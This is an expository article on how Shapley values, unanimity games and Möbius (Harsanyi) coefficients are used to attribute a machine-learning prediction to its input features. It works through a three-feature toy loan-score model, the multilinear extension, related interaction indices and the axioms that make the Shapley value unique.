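# Unanimity games, Shapley values and Möbius coefficients in explaining machine-learning predictions

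## How a model's prediction is turned into a cooperative game

The Shapley value, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, is a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what players can gain by working together. Machine-learning researchers now use it to decide how much of a single prediction to credit to each part of the input, treating those parts as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

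To explain a model's prediction with Shapley values, someone must first construct a cooperative game from the model. Like every cooperative game, it is a weighted sum of unanimity games, each of which has value 1 when all the members of a given group are present and 0 otherwise. The weights are the game's Möbius coefficients, and they determine the Shapley value and the usual measures of interaction between features.

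### Black boxes and attributions

Here, a machine-learning model is a function f that takes a list of facts about one case, called features, and returns a number, such as a credit score or the probability of a disease. The instance is the input whose prediction someone wants to explain.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so anyone can read off what each feature added to the total. With a large neural network, an engineer can feed in inputs, watch the outputs and print every parameter, and still not know why an applicant got a particular score. People call such a model a black box. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noted that on large modern datasets the most accurate model is often one that even experts struggle to interpret. For a bank, this is also a legal and commercial problem. The Bank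 for International Settlements (BIS), in *Managing explanations* (2025), counted explainability among the conditions of regulatory compliance and consumer trust, and warned that complex models often lack it.

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides a single prediction among the features. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give the example of a model that makes loan decisions, where the attributions show how influential each feature was for a specific applicant. A feature with a positive number raised the applicant's score, and one with a negative number lowered it. The attributions are computed separately for each applicant.

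Measuring each feature's contribution to a prediction requires trying every combination of present and missing features, because hiding one feature at a time can miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) illustrate this in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* with the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. If either value is hidden, the result is still 1 because the other value determines it. Hiding one value at a time therefore gives both a contribution of zero and leaves the result unexplained, even though each value matters a great deal when the other is also missing.

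### Features as players, masked inputs as coalitions

Let N be the set of all n features. A coalition S is a subset of N whose features count as present while the others count as absent. A cooperative game is a function v that gives every coalition a number v(S), its payoff. Here the payoff is the model's output when only the features in S are present.

That last phrase hides a difficulty, because most models cannot run on an input with holes in it. Something has to fill the holes. The rule that says what fills them is the value function, and the simplest one uses a baseline: a fixed reference input x′ whose values stand in for absent features. In symbols,

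v(S) = f(x_S ; x′_{N∖S}),

which means that the features in S keep the values they have in the instance x, and all the others take their values from x′. Other value functions average over many possible replacements, and they can give quite different games.

In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, for example, Van Batenburg (2025) divides a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels into four large patches. The patches are the players, and black is the baseline. The payoff of the coalition of patches 2 and 3 is the classifier's score for the image with patches 1 and 4 blacked out. The players need not be the raw inputs. This image has 65,536 pixels, but the game has only four players and therefore sixteen coalitions. The person who wants the explanation chooses how to group the pixels.

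For calculations by hand, a toy loan score will do. It has three features, each of which is 1 or 0:

- x₁ = 1 if the applicant has a steady job
- x₂ = 1 if the applicant has savings
- x₃ = 1 if the applicant has missed a payment

The model is f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂ − 3x₁x₂x₃. A steady job (x₁) adds 2 points, savings (x₂) add 1, and having both adds another 4. A missed payment (x₃) subtracts 3 points, but only if the applicant has both the job and the savings. A sensible bank wouldn't write that last rule on purpose, but a trained model might learn something like it.

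The instance is an applicant with a job, savings and a missed payment, so x = (1,1,1). The baseline is (0,0,0). Three features form 2³ = 8 coalitions, and running the model once for each gives the whole game.

| Features present | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | 0 |
| job | (1,0,0) | 2 |
| savings | (0,1,0) | 1 |
| missed payment | (0,0,1) | 0 |
| job, savings | (1,1,0) | 7 |
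| job, missed payment | (1,0,1) | 2 |
| savings, missed payment | (0,1,1) | 1 |
| all three | (1,1,1) | 4 |

When the job is absent in the table, the model scores an applicant who has no steady job, not one whose job is unknown to the bank. Game theorists usually require the empty coalition to have a value of zero, and the toy score meets this condition. If the baseline's score is not zero, one can subtract it from every v(S) without changing the differences between coalitions. The attribution shares out the difference between the instance's score and the baseline's, here 4 − 0 = 4.

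### Marginal contributions and the Shapley value

The marginal contribution of a feature i to a coalition S is the change in v when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It depends heavily on which features S already contains. Savings add 1 point to the empty coalition, 5 points to a coalition containing only the job, and 2 points to one containing the job and the missed payment. The definition does not determine which of these values should count as the contribution of savings.

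A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the features can join the coalition. In each order, the features join one at a time, starting from the empty set, and each is credited with the change in the coalition's value when it joins. With three features there are six orders, so each Shapley value is the mean of six marginal contributions.

| Order of joining | Job | Savings | Missed payment |
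|---|---|---|---|
| job, savings, missed payment | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| job, missed payment, savings | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| savings, job, missed payment | 6 | 1 | −3 |
| savings, missed payment, job | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| missed payment, job, savings | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| missed payment, savings, job | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3** | **2** | **−1** |

The Shapley values are therefore 3 for the job, 2 for the savings and −1 for the missed payment. They add up to 4, the score of the instance, because the entries in every row add up to 4. Each row lists the changes in score as the features are added one at a time, from the empty coalition to the full one.

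Hiding one feature at a time from the full coalition would have given different values. The score falls by 3 without the job and by 2 without the savings, but rises by 3, from 4 to 7, without the missed payment. The resulting values of 3, 2 and −3 add up to 2, which leaves half of the score unexplained. However, −3 is the right figure for an applicant who wants to know how many points she lost because of the missed payment. The Shapley value of −1 is an average over six orders, and in four of them the missed payment joins before the job, the savings or both, and so has no effect on the score.

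The usual formula for the Shapley value does not mention orders at all. For a game with n features it reads

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution. The first is a weight, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explained it by a counting argument. In how many orders does feature i arrive to find exactly the members of S already there? Those members can line up in |S|! ways, then comes i, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 features can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Divide by the n! orders in total, and the weight is the probability of that encounter when all orders are equally likely.

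With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of two. For the job this gives

φ₁ = (1/3)·2 + (1/6)·6 + (1/6)·2 + (1/3)·3 = 3,

in agreement with the table. The formula is more economical than the list of orders, because many orders share the same coalition, but it still needs the value of every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each new feature.

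### From Shapley's paper to SHAP

This arithmetic existed before it reached machine learning. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, described the value as a central solution concept of cooperative game theory, with applications to economic and political models. Shapley (1967) gave a friendly introduction in a short paper for management scientists, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*. He described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random, and began with an example in which a landlord owns a cornfield but does not work, and peasants work but own no land. A peasant who arrives before the landlord adds nothing. When the landlord arrives, he adds the entire crop that the peasants already there can grow, so his share is the average crop over all the numbers of peasants he might find. His land adds nothing without labour, just as the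 missed payment in the loan example does not lower the score without a job and savings.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to single predictions. In earlier work they had retrained the classifier for every set of features, which is slow and, worse, explains a different model each time. In 2010 they kept one trained classifier and averaged its predictions over all possible values of the absent features, weighting each value equally. In their treatment of "1 OR 1", the chance of a 1 is 3/4 when neither value is known and 1 when either or both are known. The Shapley value splits the difference of 1/4 equally, giving 1/8 to each side, whereas the older methods gave nothing to either.

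Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, presented their work as an extension of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's. A year later they named the method SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and it became famous under that name. In their 2017 paper, they observed that six existing methods all approximate the model, near one instance, by a sum with one term per feature. Three of the six already used Shapley's equations. The others, including the popular methods LIME and DeepLIFT, had been derived in other ways. Lundberg and Lee then argued that the Shapley values are the only choice of terms that satisfies a short list of desirable properties.

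By October 2025, Google Scholar listed more than 29,000 citations of the paper, according to van Batenburg. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a study of fraud detection and other risk decisions, calls Shapley values the "de facto standard" for feature attribution. It also compares eight versions of the method, even though uniqueness was the main argument for using it. All eight use the same Shapley formula, but they apply it to different games because they differ in what they substitute for absent features.

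### Two functions, v and f

This reveals a gap in the argument for Shapley explanations. The case for the Shapley value rests on a proof that only one rule meets a set of axioms, which are conditions that any fair division should meet. Those axioms concern the game v, but the person who asks for an explanation wants to know about the model f. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that there are "two functions at work here", and that a property of one need not be a property of the other. For instance, they found that under some value functions a feature the model never uses can receive a share of the prediction.

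Baseline replacement avoids that problem. If f ignores a feature, replacing its value with the baseline's changes nothing, so the feature's marginal contributions are all zero. But these contributions can also all be zero when f does use the feature, and the game can leave out much of what the model does. Suppose that savings can take any value between 0 and 1, and add the term 100x₂(1 − x₂) to the loan score. An applicant with x₂ = 1/2 now gets 25 extra points, far more than anything else in the model could give her. But the new term is zero when x₂ is 0 or 1, the only values it takes in the eight masked inputs. The two models therefore have the same game and the same Shapley values, 3, 2 and −1. As van Batenburg noted, the Shapley values do not depend on how f behaves outside the masked inputs.

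Averaging over replacements can still give a contribution of zero to a feature that the model uses, although Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that the theory guarantees that their contributions "will reveal the influence of feature values", whatever the classifier has learned. Consider a model with one feature, whose output is 0, 1/2 or 1 according to whether the feature is low, medium or high. For a medium instance, the output and the average output are both 1/2, so the contribution is zero. This is the correct Shapley value of the game, but it would be a poor guide to a model whose output depends only on that feature.

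Lundberg and Lee were more careful on this point, at least when stating their result that the attribution is unique *for a given* way of mapping coalitions to inputs. Shapley raised a similar worry in 1967, when he warned that the numbers v(S) do not always adequately describe the situation they represent. He was thinking of threats that harm whoever carries them out and of players with no common currency, rather than partly blacked-out images, but the difficulty is similar. A theorem about v applies to f only if something further connects the two, and the axioms do not supply that connection.

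## Unanimity games and Möbius coefficients

The loan model has four terms, with coefficients 2, 1, 4 and −3. Its game is a table of eight coalition values. Although −3 is not one of these values, anyone with the table can calculate all four coefficients without the formula for f. The same calculation works on the game of a neural network, where the coefficients can't be read off the model. The calculation relies on writing the game as a sum of much simpler games.

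### Unanimity games

For any non-empty group of features T, the unanimity game is

u_T(S) = 1 if T ⊆ S, and 0 otherwise.

The unanimity game for the group of job and savings has the value 1 for the coalition {job, savings} and for the coalition of all three features, and 0 for the other six coalitions. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014), in *Veto players, the kernel of the Shapley value and its characterization*, describe such a game as a vote in which only the members of T hold a veto. A coalition wins if it includes all of them, whether or not it has other members.

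The game u_T is a logical AND of the features in T, and it has the form of an interaction term in a regression. Let zᵢ equal 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent. Then u_T is the product of the zᵢ over the members of T, because a product of zeros and ones equals 1 only when every factor is 1. For example, the unanimity game of job and savings is z₁z₂.

There is one unanimity game for each non-empty coalition, so n features have 2ⁿ − 1 of them. They form a basis of the games with v(∅) = 0, which means that every such game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. A game with v(∅) = 0 has one freely chosen value for each non-empty coalition, so the space of these games has dimension 2ⁿ − 1. Since this equals the number of unanimity games, we only need to show that they are linearly independent to prove that they form a basis.

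Suppose that some weighted sum of the unanimity games is zero for every coalition although not all the weights are zero. Let T be a smallest group with a non-zero weight. Any other group with a non-zero weight is at least as large as T, so it doesn't fit inside T, and its unanimity game is 0 at the coalition T. The sum at T therefore equals the weight of T, which is not zero, and this contradicts the assumption.

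The most obvious other basis consists of games that are worth 1 for a single coalition and 0 for every other, including larger ones. Béal and colleagues call these Dirac games. The weight on the Dirac game for coalition S is v(S), so a table of the values of v is already its expansion in this basis.

The advantage of the unanimity basis is that null features drop out of it. A player is null exactly when every group containing that player has weight zero (Dehez, 2015, *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*). To find a null feature in the table, one would have to compare each coalition that lacks the feature with the coalition formed by adding it.

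### From coalition values to coefficients

Write a(T) for the weight of u_T. This is the Möbius coefficient of T. A unanimity game contributes to v(S) only if its whole group lies inside S, so

v(S) = Σ a(T), summed over all T ⊆ S.

One can solve these equations from the smallest groups upwards. A single feature has no smaller non-empty group inside it, so a(1) = 2, a(2) = 1 and a(3) = 0, straight from the table. (Here a(1) is short for a({1}), and a(12) for a({1,2}).) Job and savings together are worth 7, and the single features already account for 2 + 1, which leaves a(12) = 4. The job and the missed payment are worth 2, all of it due to the job, so a(13) = 0. In the same way a(23) = 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. Finally, all three features are worth 4, while the smaller groups add up to 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, so a(123) = −3. The game is

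v = 2u₁ + u₂ + 4u₁₂ − 3u₁₂₃.

All three zeros follow from a lemma that Dehez reports. Dehez calls player i necessary for player j if j never contributes anything without i, and the lemma states that every group containing j but not i then has coefficient zero. The missed payment has no effect unless the job and the savings are both present, so both are necessary for it. Of the four groups that contain the missed payment, only the group of all three can therefore have a non-zero coefficient.

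Game theorists call these coefficients Harsanyi dividends. According to Dehez, Shapley showed in 1953 that the unanimity games form a basis, and John Harsanyi gave the coefficients an economic meaning in 1959. Harsanyi treated a(T) as a payment, positive or negative, that the coalition T makes to its members. It equals what T achieves beyond the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. The dividends of all the coalitions within S, including S itself, therefore add up to v(S). Harsanyi also found that if each coalition splits its dividend equally among its members, every player receives their Shapley value.

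A second formula gives each coefficient directly, without computing the smaller ones first:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all T ⊆ S.

The sign is plus for S itself, minus for the groups with one feature fewer, plus again for those with two fewer, and so on. For the three loan features,

a(123) = 4 − (7 + 2 + 1) + (2 + 1 + 0) − 0 = −3,

where the first bracket holds the values of the three pairs, the second those of the single features, and the last 0 is the value of the empty coalition.

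To prove the formula, replace each v(T) on the right by the sum of the coefficients a(R) over all R ⊆ T. Each a(R) then appears once for every group T that lies between R and S, with the sign that belongs to T. Let m be the number of features in S but not in R. A group T in between leaves out k of these m features, for some k from 0 to m, and there are C(m,k) ways to choose which ones. The total multiplier of a(R) is therefore

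Σ C(m,k)(−1)^k = (1 − 1)^m, summed over k from 0 to m.

If m is at least 1, this is zero. If m = 0, then R = S and the multiplier is 1, so only a(S) remains. For example, a(1) enters the calculation of a(123) through the groups {1}, {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}, with signs +, −, − and +, so it cancels.

This is a special case of the general Möbius inversion formula. August Möbius derived the original version in 1832 for sums over the divisors of a whole number. Rota (1964), in *On the Foundations of Combinatorial Theory*, built a theory of counting on the general version and credited earlier statements of it to Weisner, Philip Hall and Ward.

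Rota compared the formula to the fundamental theorem of calculus. A shopkeeper who has recorded only the running total of her takings can recover each day's takings by subtracting the previous day's total. The values v(S) are also running totals, but over subsets instead of days, and a subset can have several immediate predecessors. Subtracting the totals for all of them removes the contributions of smaller subsets too many times. The inclusion-exclusion principle corrects for this by adding some back, then subtracting again.

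Rota's version covers any ordering in which only finitely many elements lie between any two others, so the method also works when some coalitions are forbidden. Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022), in *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, applied it to games with a hierarchy of players, in which a player can join a coalition only with all of his subordinates. The unanimity games of the permitted coalitions still form a basis.

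### Negative coefficients

A negative coefficient means that a group is worth less than the sum of the coefficients of the smaller groups inside it. In the loan example, it reflects a penalty. The coefficients of the smaller groups add up to 7, but the applicant with all three features scores only 4.

A negative coefficient need not be a penalty, however. In the game that Štrumbelj and Kononenko built from the expression "1 OR 1", knowing either value raises the expected output by 1/4, and knowing both raises it by the same 1/4. Hence a(1) = a(2) = 1/4, while a(12) = 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. Neither value ever lowers the expected output. The two single coefficients count the same gain twice, and the negative coefficient subtracts one of the two. We therefore can't tell from the −1/4 alone whether the values are redundant or harmful together.

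The −3 belongs to the whole group, not just to the missed payment, and the three features play identical roles in u₁₂₃. When savings are present, the job adds 6 points without the missed payment and 3 points with it. The −3 can be described either as a 3-point loss from the missed payment or as a halving of what the job adds for an applicant with savings.

Dehez notes that any game is the difference of two games with no negative coefficients. For the loan example, these are 2u₁ + u₂ + 4u₁₂ and 3u₁₂₃. In a game with no negative coefficients, adding a feature never lowers the payoff. The converse is false, since the OR game has a negative coefficient even though adding a feature never lowers its payoff.

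### The multilinear extension

So far each zᵢ has been 0 or 1. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, let it take any value in between. The multilinear extension of a game is the function

g(z₁, …, zₙ) = Σ a(T) ∏ zᵢ,

where the sum runs over all groups T and each product over the members of T. It is linear in each variable when the others stay fixed, and it equals v(S) when the members of S have zᵢ = 1 and the other features have zᵢ = 0. No other function has both properties.

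In their paper on *TN-SHAP-G*, a method for explaining predictions about graphs, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) interpret the values in between probabilistically. If each feature i joins the coalition independently with probability zᵢ, then g is the expected value of v for the resulting coalition.

For the loan, g = 2z₁ + z₂ + 4z₁z₂ − 3z₁z₂z₃. This has the same form as f, but the variables have different meanings. Setting x₂ = 1/2 gives the model an applicant with half the savings, whereas setting z₂ = 1/2 means the savings are present with probability 1/2. The extra term 100x₂(1 − x₂) in the altered loan model changes f but not g, because g depends only on the eight coalition values.

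The derivative of g with respect to zᵢ is the expected marginal contribution of feature i. For the job, it is 2 + 4z₂ − 3z₂z₃. If all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1, so that z₁ = z₂ = z₃ = t, they follow the main diagonal of the cube, and the derivative becomes 2 + 4t − 3t². Its integral from 0 to 1 is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, which is the Shapley value of the job. For savings, the integral of 1 + 4t − 3t² is 2, and for the missed payment, the integral of −3t² is −1.

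To see why this works, suppose each feature arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely. If feature i arrives at time t, each of the others is already there with probability t, so the expected marginal contribution of i is the derivative of g at (t, …, t). Integrating over t averages this contribution over all arrival times, and therefore over all orders, which is the definition of the Shapley value.

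The probability that exactly the features in S are present at time t is t^|S| (1 − t)^(n−|S|−1). Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!, the weight of S in the usual formula. One can also integrate the Möbius terms one at a time. Along the diagonal, the term for T has derivative a(T)·t^(|T|−1) with respect to each member of T, which integrates to a(T)/|T|, Harsanyi's equal share.

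### Five representations of one game

The diagonal also connects the Shapley value to several other quantities. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens (2000), in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, differentiate g once with respect to every member of a group S. On the diagonal this gives

Σ a(T) t^(|T|−|S|), summed over all T that contain S.

At t = 0 only the term T = S remains, which gives the Möbius coefficient a(S). At t = 1 the result is the sum of the coefficients of all groups that contain S. Grabisch and colleagues call this sum b(S) the co-Möbius representation. At t = 1/2 the result is the Banzhaf interaction index, and integrating the expression over t from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley interaction index. Both indices average how strongly the members of S depend on one another. For single features they reduce to the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value. Owen (1975), in *Multilinear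 extensions and the banzhaf value*, had already found the Banzhaf value at the midpoint of the cube.

For the loan example, the five representations are as follows.

| Group S | v(S) | a(S), t = 0 | b(S), t = 1 | Banzhaf index, t = 1/2 | Shapley index, integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.125 | 2.083 |
| job | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.25 | 3 |
| savings | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
| missed payment | 0 | 0 | −3 | −0.75 | −1 |
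| job, savings | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| job, missed payment | 2 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| savings, missed payment | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| all three | 4 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

For a single feature, b is the amount by which the score falls when only that feature is hidden from the full coalition. For the missed payment it is −3, because hiding it raises the score by 3 points. More generally, b contains the Möbius coefficients obtained by swapping the instance and the baseline, with the sign reversed for groups with an odd number of features. The effect of having both job and savings is 4 points starting from the baseline and 1 point starting from the instance, because the missed payment is present in the instance.

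Grabisch and colleagues proved that any one of the five columns determines the other four, and gave all the conversion formulas. For instance, the Möbius coefficient of S is the sum of the Shapley indices of all groups that contain S, weighted by the Bernoulli numbers 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on. For the job, this gives 3 − (2.5 − 1.5)/2 − 3/6 = 2, the correct coefficient.

The equivalence holds only for complete columns. The three Shapley values alone do not determine the game, and neither would all the single and pairwise indices together. Béal and colleagues showed that the games in which every player's Shapley value is zero form a space of dimension 2ⁿ − 1 − n, which is 4 for three features and 1,013 for ten. Adding any of these games to another game leaves its Shapley values unchanged. For example, the linear model 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ has the same Shapley values as the loan model, although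 it has no interactions.

### Other numbers for the same group

The simplest mistake is to confuse a group's coefficient a(T) with its value v(T). Job and savings together have the value 7 and the coefficient 4, and either number could be called "the effect of job and savings". In *The Weighted Möbius Score*, Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023) call the value, measured from the baseline, the "feature isolation score" and the coefficient the "Möbius score". They also observe that ArchAttribute, an existing method for attributing predictions to groups of features, reports the isolation score. For this pair it would give 7, which includes the 3 points that the job and the savings contribute separately.

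A Möbius coefficient can also differ from the coefficient in the model's own formula. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld consider a polynomial whose terms include β₁x₁, β₃x₁² and β₅x₁x₂, with a baseline of zero. The Möbius coefficient of feature 1 is β₁x₁ + β₃x₁², and that of the pair is β₅x₁x₂. Möbius coefficients therefore depend on the instance, and each one merges all the terms that involve the same features. In the loan example the two kinds of coefficient are equal because every feature is 1 in the instance and 0 in the baseline. If the baseline for savings were 1/2 instead of 0, the same model would have an a(12) of 2 instead of 4 and an a(1) of 4 instead of 2.

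A regression coefficient is further removed, since it normally comes from a data set of many cases. Even a regression on the eight coalition values of a single instance recovers the Möbius coefficients only if it includes every product term. With many features, analysts have to omit most of these terms. Grabisch and colleagues worked out how this affects the remaining coefficients when v is fitted by least squares, with equal weight on all coalitions and only the terms for groups up to a given size.

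For the loan game without the triple term, their formula gives 2.75 for the job, 1.75 for savings and 0.75 for the missed payment. The pair of job and savings gets 2.5, each of the other pairs gets −1.5, and the constant is −0.375. A missed payment never raises the score of anyone in the table, though a reader might conclude from its coefficient that it adds three quarters of a point by itself. The positive coefficient only compensates for the two negative pairs, which stand in for the missing triple term.

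Fourier coefficients, which are common in computer science, use yet another basis. Each group has a parity function instead of an AND. Each member counts as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and the function is the product of these signs. The formula that Grabisch and colleagues give for recovering v from the Banzhaf indices is an expansion of this kind. The coefficient of T is its Banzhaf index divided by 2^|T|. In the loan example, this is 0.625 for the pair of job and savings and −0.375 for all three features.

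The missed payment alone also gets −0.375, and so does each pair that contains it, although the Möbius coefficients of these groups are all zero. This is because zᵢ = (1 + sᵢ)/2, where sᵢ is the sign of feature i. The single term −3z₁z₂z₃ therefore becomes −(3/8)(1 + s₁)(1 + s₂)(1 + s₃), which contributes −0.375 to each of the eight groups when expanded.

Parity functions have the compensating advantage that an analyst can drop the triple parity term, keep the other parity coefficients unchanged, and still have the best least-squares fit. This works because the product of any two different parity functions averages to zero over all coalitions. Unanimity games overlap, so dropping one requires changing the coefficients of the others, which is why the missed payment's coefficient became 0.75.

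## The Shapley axioms and the proof that they allow only one answer

Harsanyi's equal split of each Möbius coefficient gives the same attributions as averaging over all orders of joining. Shapley justified the equal split and the equal weighting of orders indirectly, by writing down conditions that a fair division should meet and proving that only one rule meets them all.

### Four conditions on a rule

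A rule here is a function φ that takes any game v on the features in N and returns a number φᵢ(v) for each feature i. The usual modern list has four axioms.

- Efficiency: the numbers φᵢ(v) add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
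- Additivity: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) for any two games v and w, where v + w is the game with value v(S) + w(S) at each S.

Shapley's own list had only three axioms, according to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, because his efficiency axiom also covered null players. It required that if only the members of a coalition T affect the payoff, their shares must add up to v(T). If an outsider is added to T, the condition still holds and the total is still v(T), so the outsider must get 0.

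For features, efficiency means that the attributions add up to the whole gap between the applicant's score and the baseline's. The applicant can check them against the 4 points she got, whereas hiding one feature at a time explained only 2. Symmetry means that two features with the same effect in every coalition get the same number, whatever their names or column positions. The null-player axiom means that a feature that never changes the output gets zero.

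*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who described symmetry as equal treatment for feature values with "an identical influence on the prediction". Strictly, the axiom concerns only their influence on the coalition values.

Additivity applies when one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs. If a bank adds a fraud score to a credit score, the amount attributed to savings in the total should be the sum of the amounts attributed to savings in the two scores. Additivity is convenient, but it is harder to see why an explanation of a single score would be unfair without it.

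### Why only one rule is left

Shapley's theorem states that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. The proof starts with the game c·u_T, which is worth c when every player in T is present and 0 otherwise. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) describes such a game as a model with a single "feature cross", a product term with coefficient c.

A feature outside T never changes the value of this game, so by the null-player axiom it gets 0. If a coalition lacks any two features in T, it is worth 0 after either one joins, because the other is still missing. By symmetry, all features in T therefore get equal shares. By efficiency, these shares add up to c, so each is c/|T|.

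Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of games a(T)·u_T, and additivity extends the answer to the sum:

φᵢ(v) = Σ a(T)/|T|, summed over all groups T that contain i.

For the loan, with v = 2u₁ + u₂ + 4u₁₂ − 3u₁₂₃, this gives

- job: 2 + 4/2 − 3/3 = 3
- savings: 1 + 4/2 − 3/3 = 2
- missed payment: −3/3 = −1

Starting from c·u_T rather than u_T helps because additivity alone doesn't let us multiply an attribution by an arbitrary real number. Proofs that begin with u_T therefore usually assume linearity, which covers multiples as well as sums. Sarpong and Commey do this in their short version of the argument, and *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) also states the theorem with linearity.

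So far we have shown that at most one rule satisfies the four axioms. To prove that one exists, we check that the average over orders satisfies them all. In every order the marginal contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), so their averages do too. A null feature contributes zero in every order, so its average is zero. If i and j are interchangeable, swapping their places in every order turns the contributions of one into those of the other, so their averages are equal. Finally, each marginal contribution in v + w is the sum of those in v and w, so the averages also add.

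### What happens without each axiom

If we give up any one axiom, other rules become possible. Here are four of them, applied to the loan.

| Rule | Job | Savings | Missed payment | Total | Axiom that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 | none |
| Banzhaf value | 3.25 | 2.25 | −0.75 | 4.75 | efficiency |
| One order: job, savings, missed payment | 2 | 5 | −3 | 4 | symmetry |
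| Equal split among all features | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4 | null player |
| Equal split among non-null features | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4 | additivity |

The Banzhaf value is the average of a feature's marginal contributions over all the coalitions it can join, so each coalition has the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The job contributes 2, 6, 2 and 3 points to its four coalitions, so its Banzhaf value is 13/4 = 3.25. The Shapley value puts more weight on the empty coalition and on the coalition of all the other features.

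The surplus of 0.75 comes from a single Möbius coefficient. In the game a(T)·u_T, a member of T contributes a(T) only if all the other members are already present, which is true of one coalition in 2^(|T|−1). The Banzhaf value therefore gives the members a combined |T|/2^(|T|−1) of the coefficient. That is the full coefficient for groups of one or two, but only three quarters of it for a group of three. In the loan example, the Banzhaf values include only 2.25 points of the 3-point penalty, so their total is 0.75 too high.

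Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found a similar problem when dividing blame for a team's poor performance, because the shares calculated with the Banzhaf index can add up to more than the total blame. Some researchers still accept this, and Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, list a Banzhaf method among existing ways to explain models.

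Marginal contributions in one fixed order satisfy efficiency, the null-player axiom and additivity, but not symmetry. Each coefficient a(T) goes entirely to the member of T that joins last. In the order job, savings, missed payment, savings therefore get their own 1 point and the 4 points of their pair with the job. In the reverse order, the attributions are 3, 1 and 0. Symmetry fails in the game u₁₂, where the job and savings are interchangeable but the one that joins first gets 0 and the other gets 1.

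Banks use this rule. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on stress tests and credit-loss forecasts, describes a conventional "walk" from an old forecast to a new one, in which analysts replace one input at a time. The steps always add up to the whole difference, but changing their order can materially change the amount attributed to each input. Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, study a wider class of efficient rules that treat players unequally.

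An equal split among all features breaks the null-player axiom. None of the loan game's three features is null, but if we add a fourth that the model ignores, such as the applicant's shoe size, an equal split gives each of the four 1 point, while the axiom requires shoe size to get 0.

If we split the 4 points equally among the non-null features, shoe size gets 0 and the other three get 4/3 each. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. Those three axioms determine the answer for each of the four terms of the loan game, so the rule agrees with the Shapley value on each term taken separately. Those four answers add up to 3, 2 and −1 for the three non-null features, but the rule applied to the whole game gives each of them 4/3, including a missed payment that never raises anyone's score. The rule therefore violates additivity, the only one of the four axioms that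 excludes it.

### Young's theorem

Because so much depends on additivity, a proof without it is useful. Young (1982) gave one in the working paper *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* and published the theorem in 1985. He replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with strong monotonicity: if each marginal contribution of feature i is at least as large in v as in w, then φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w). The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

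A weaker condition, marginality, is enough, as *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes in its account of the theorem. Marginality requires only that a feature with the same marginal contributions in two games get the same number in both.

The loan game shows how this can replace additivity. In the game −3u₁₂₃, the three features are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets −1. Adding 4u₁₂ does not change the marginal contributions of the missed payment, so its share stays at −1. The total is now 1, which leaves 2 for the job and savings. They are still interchangeable, so each gets 1.

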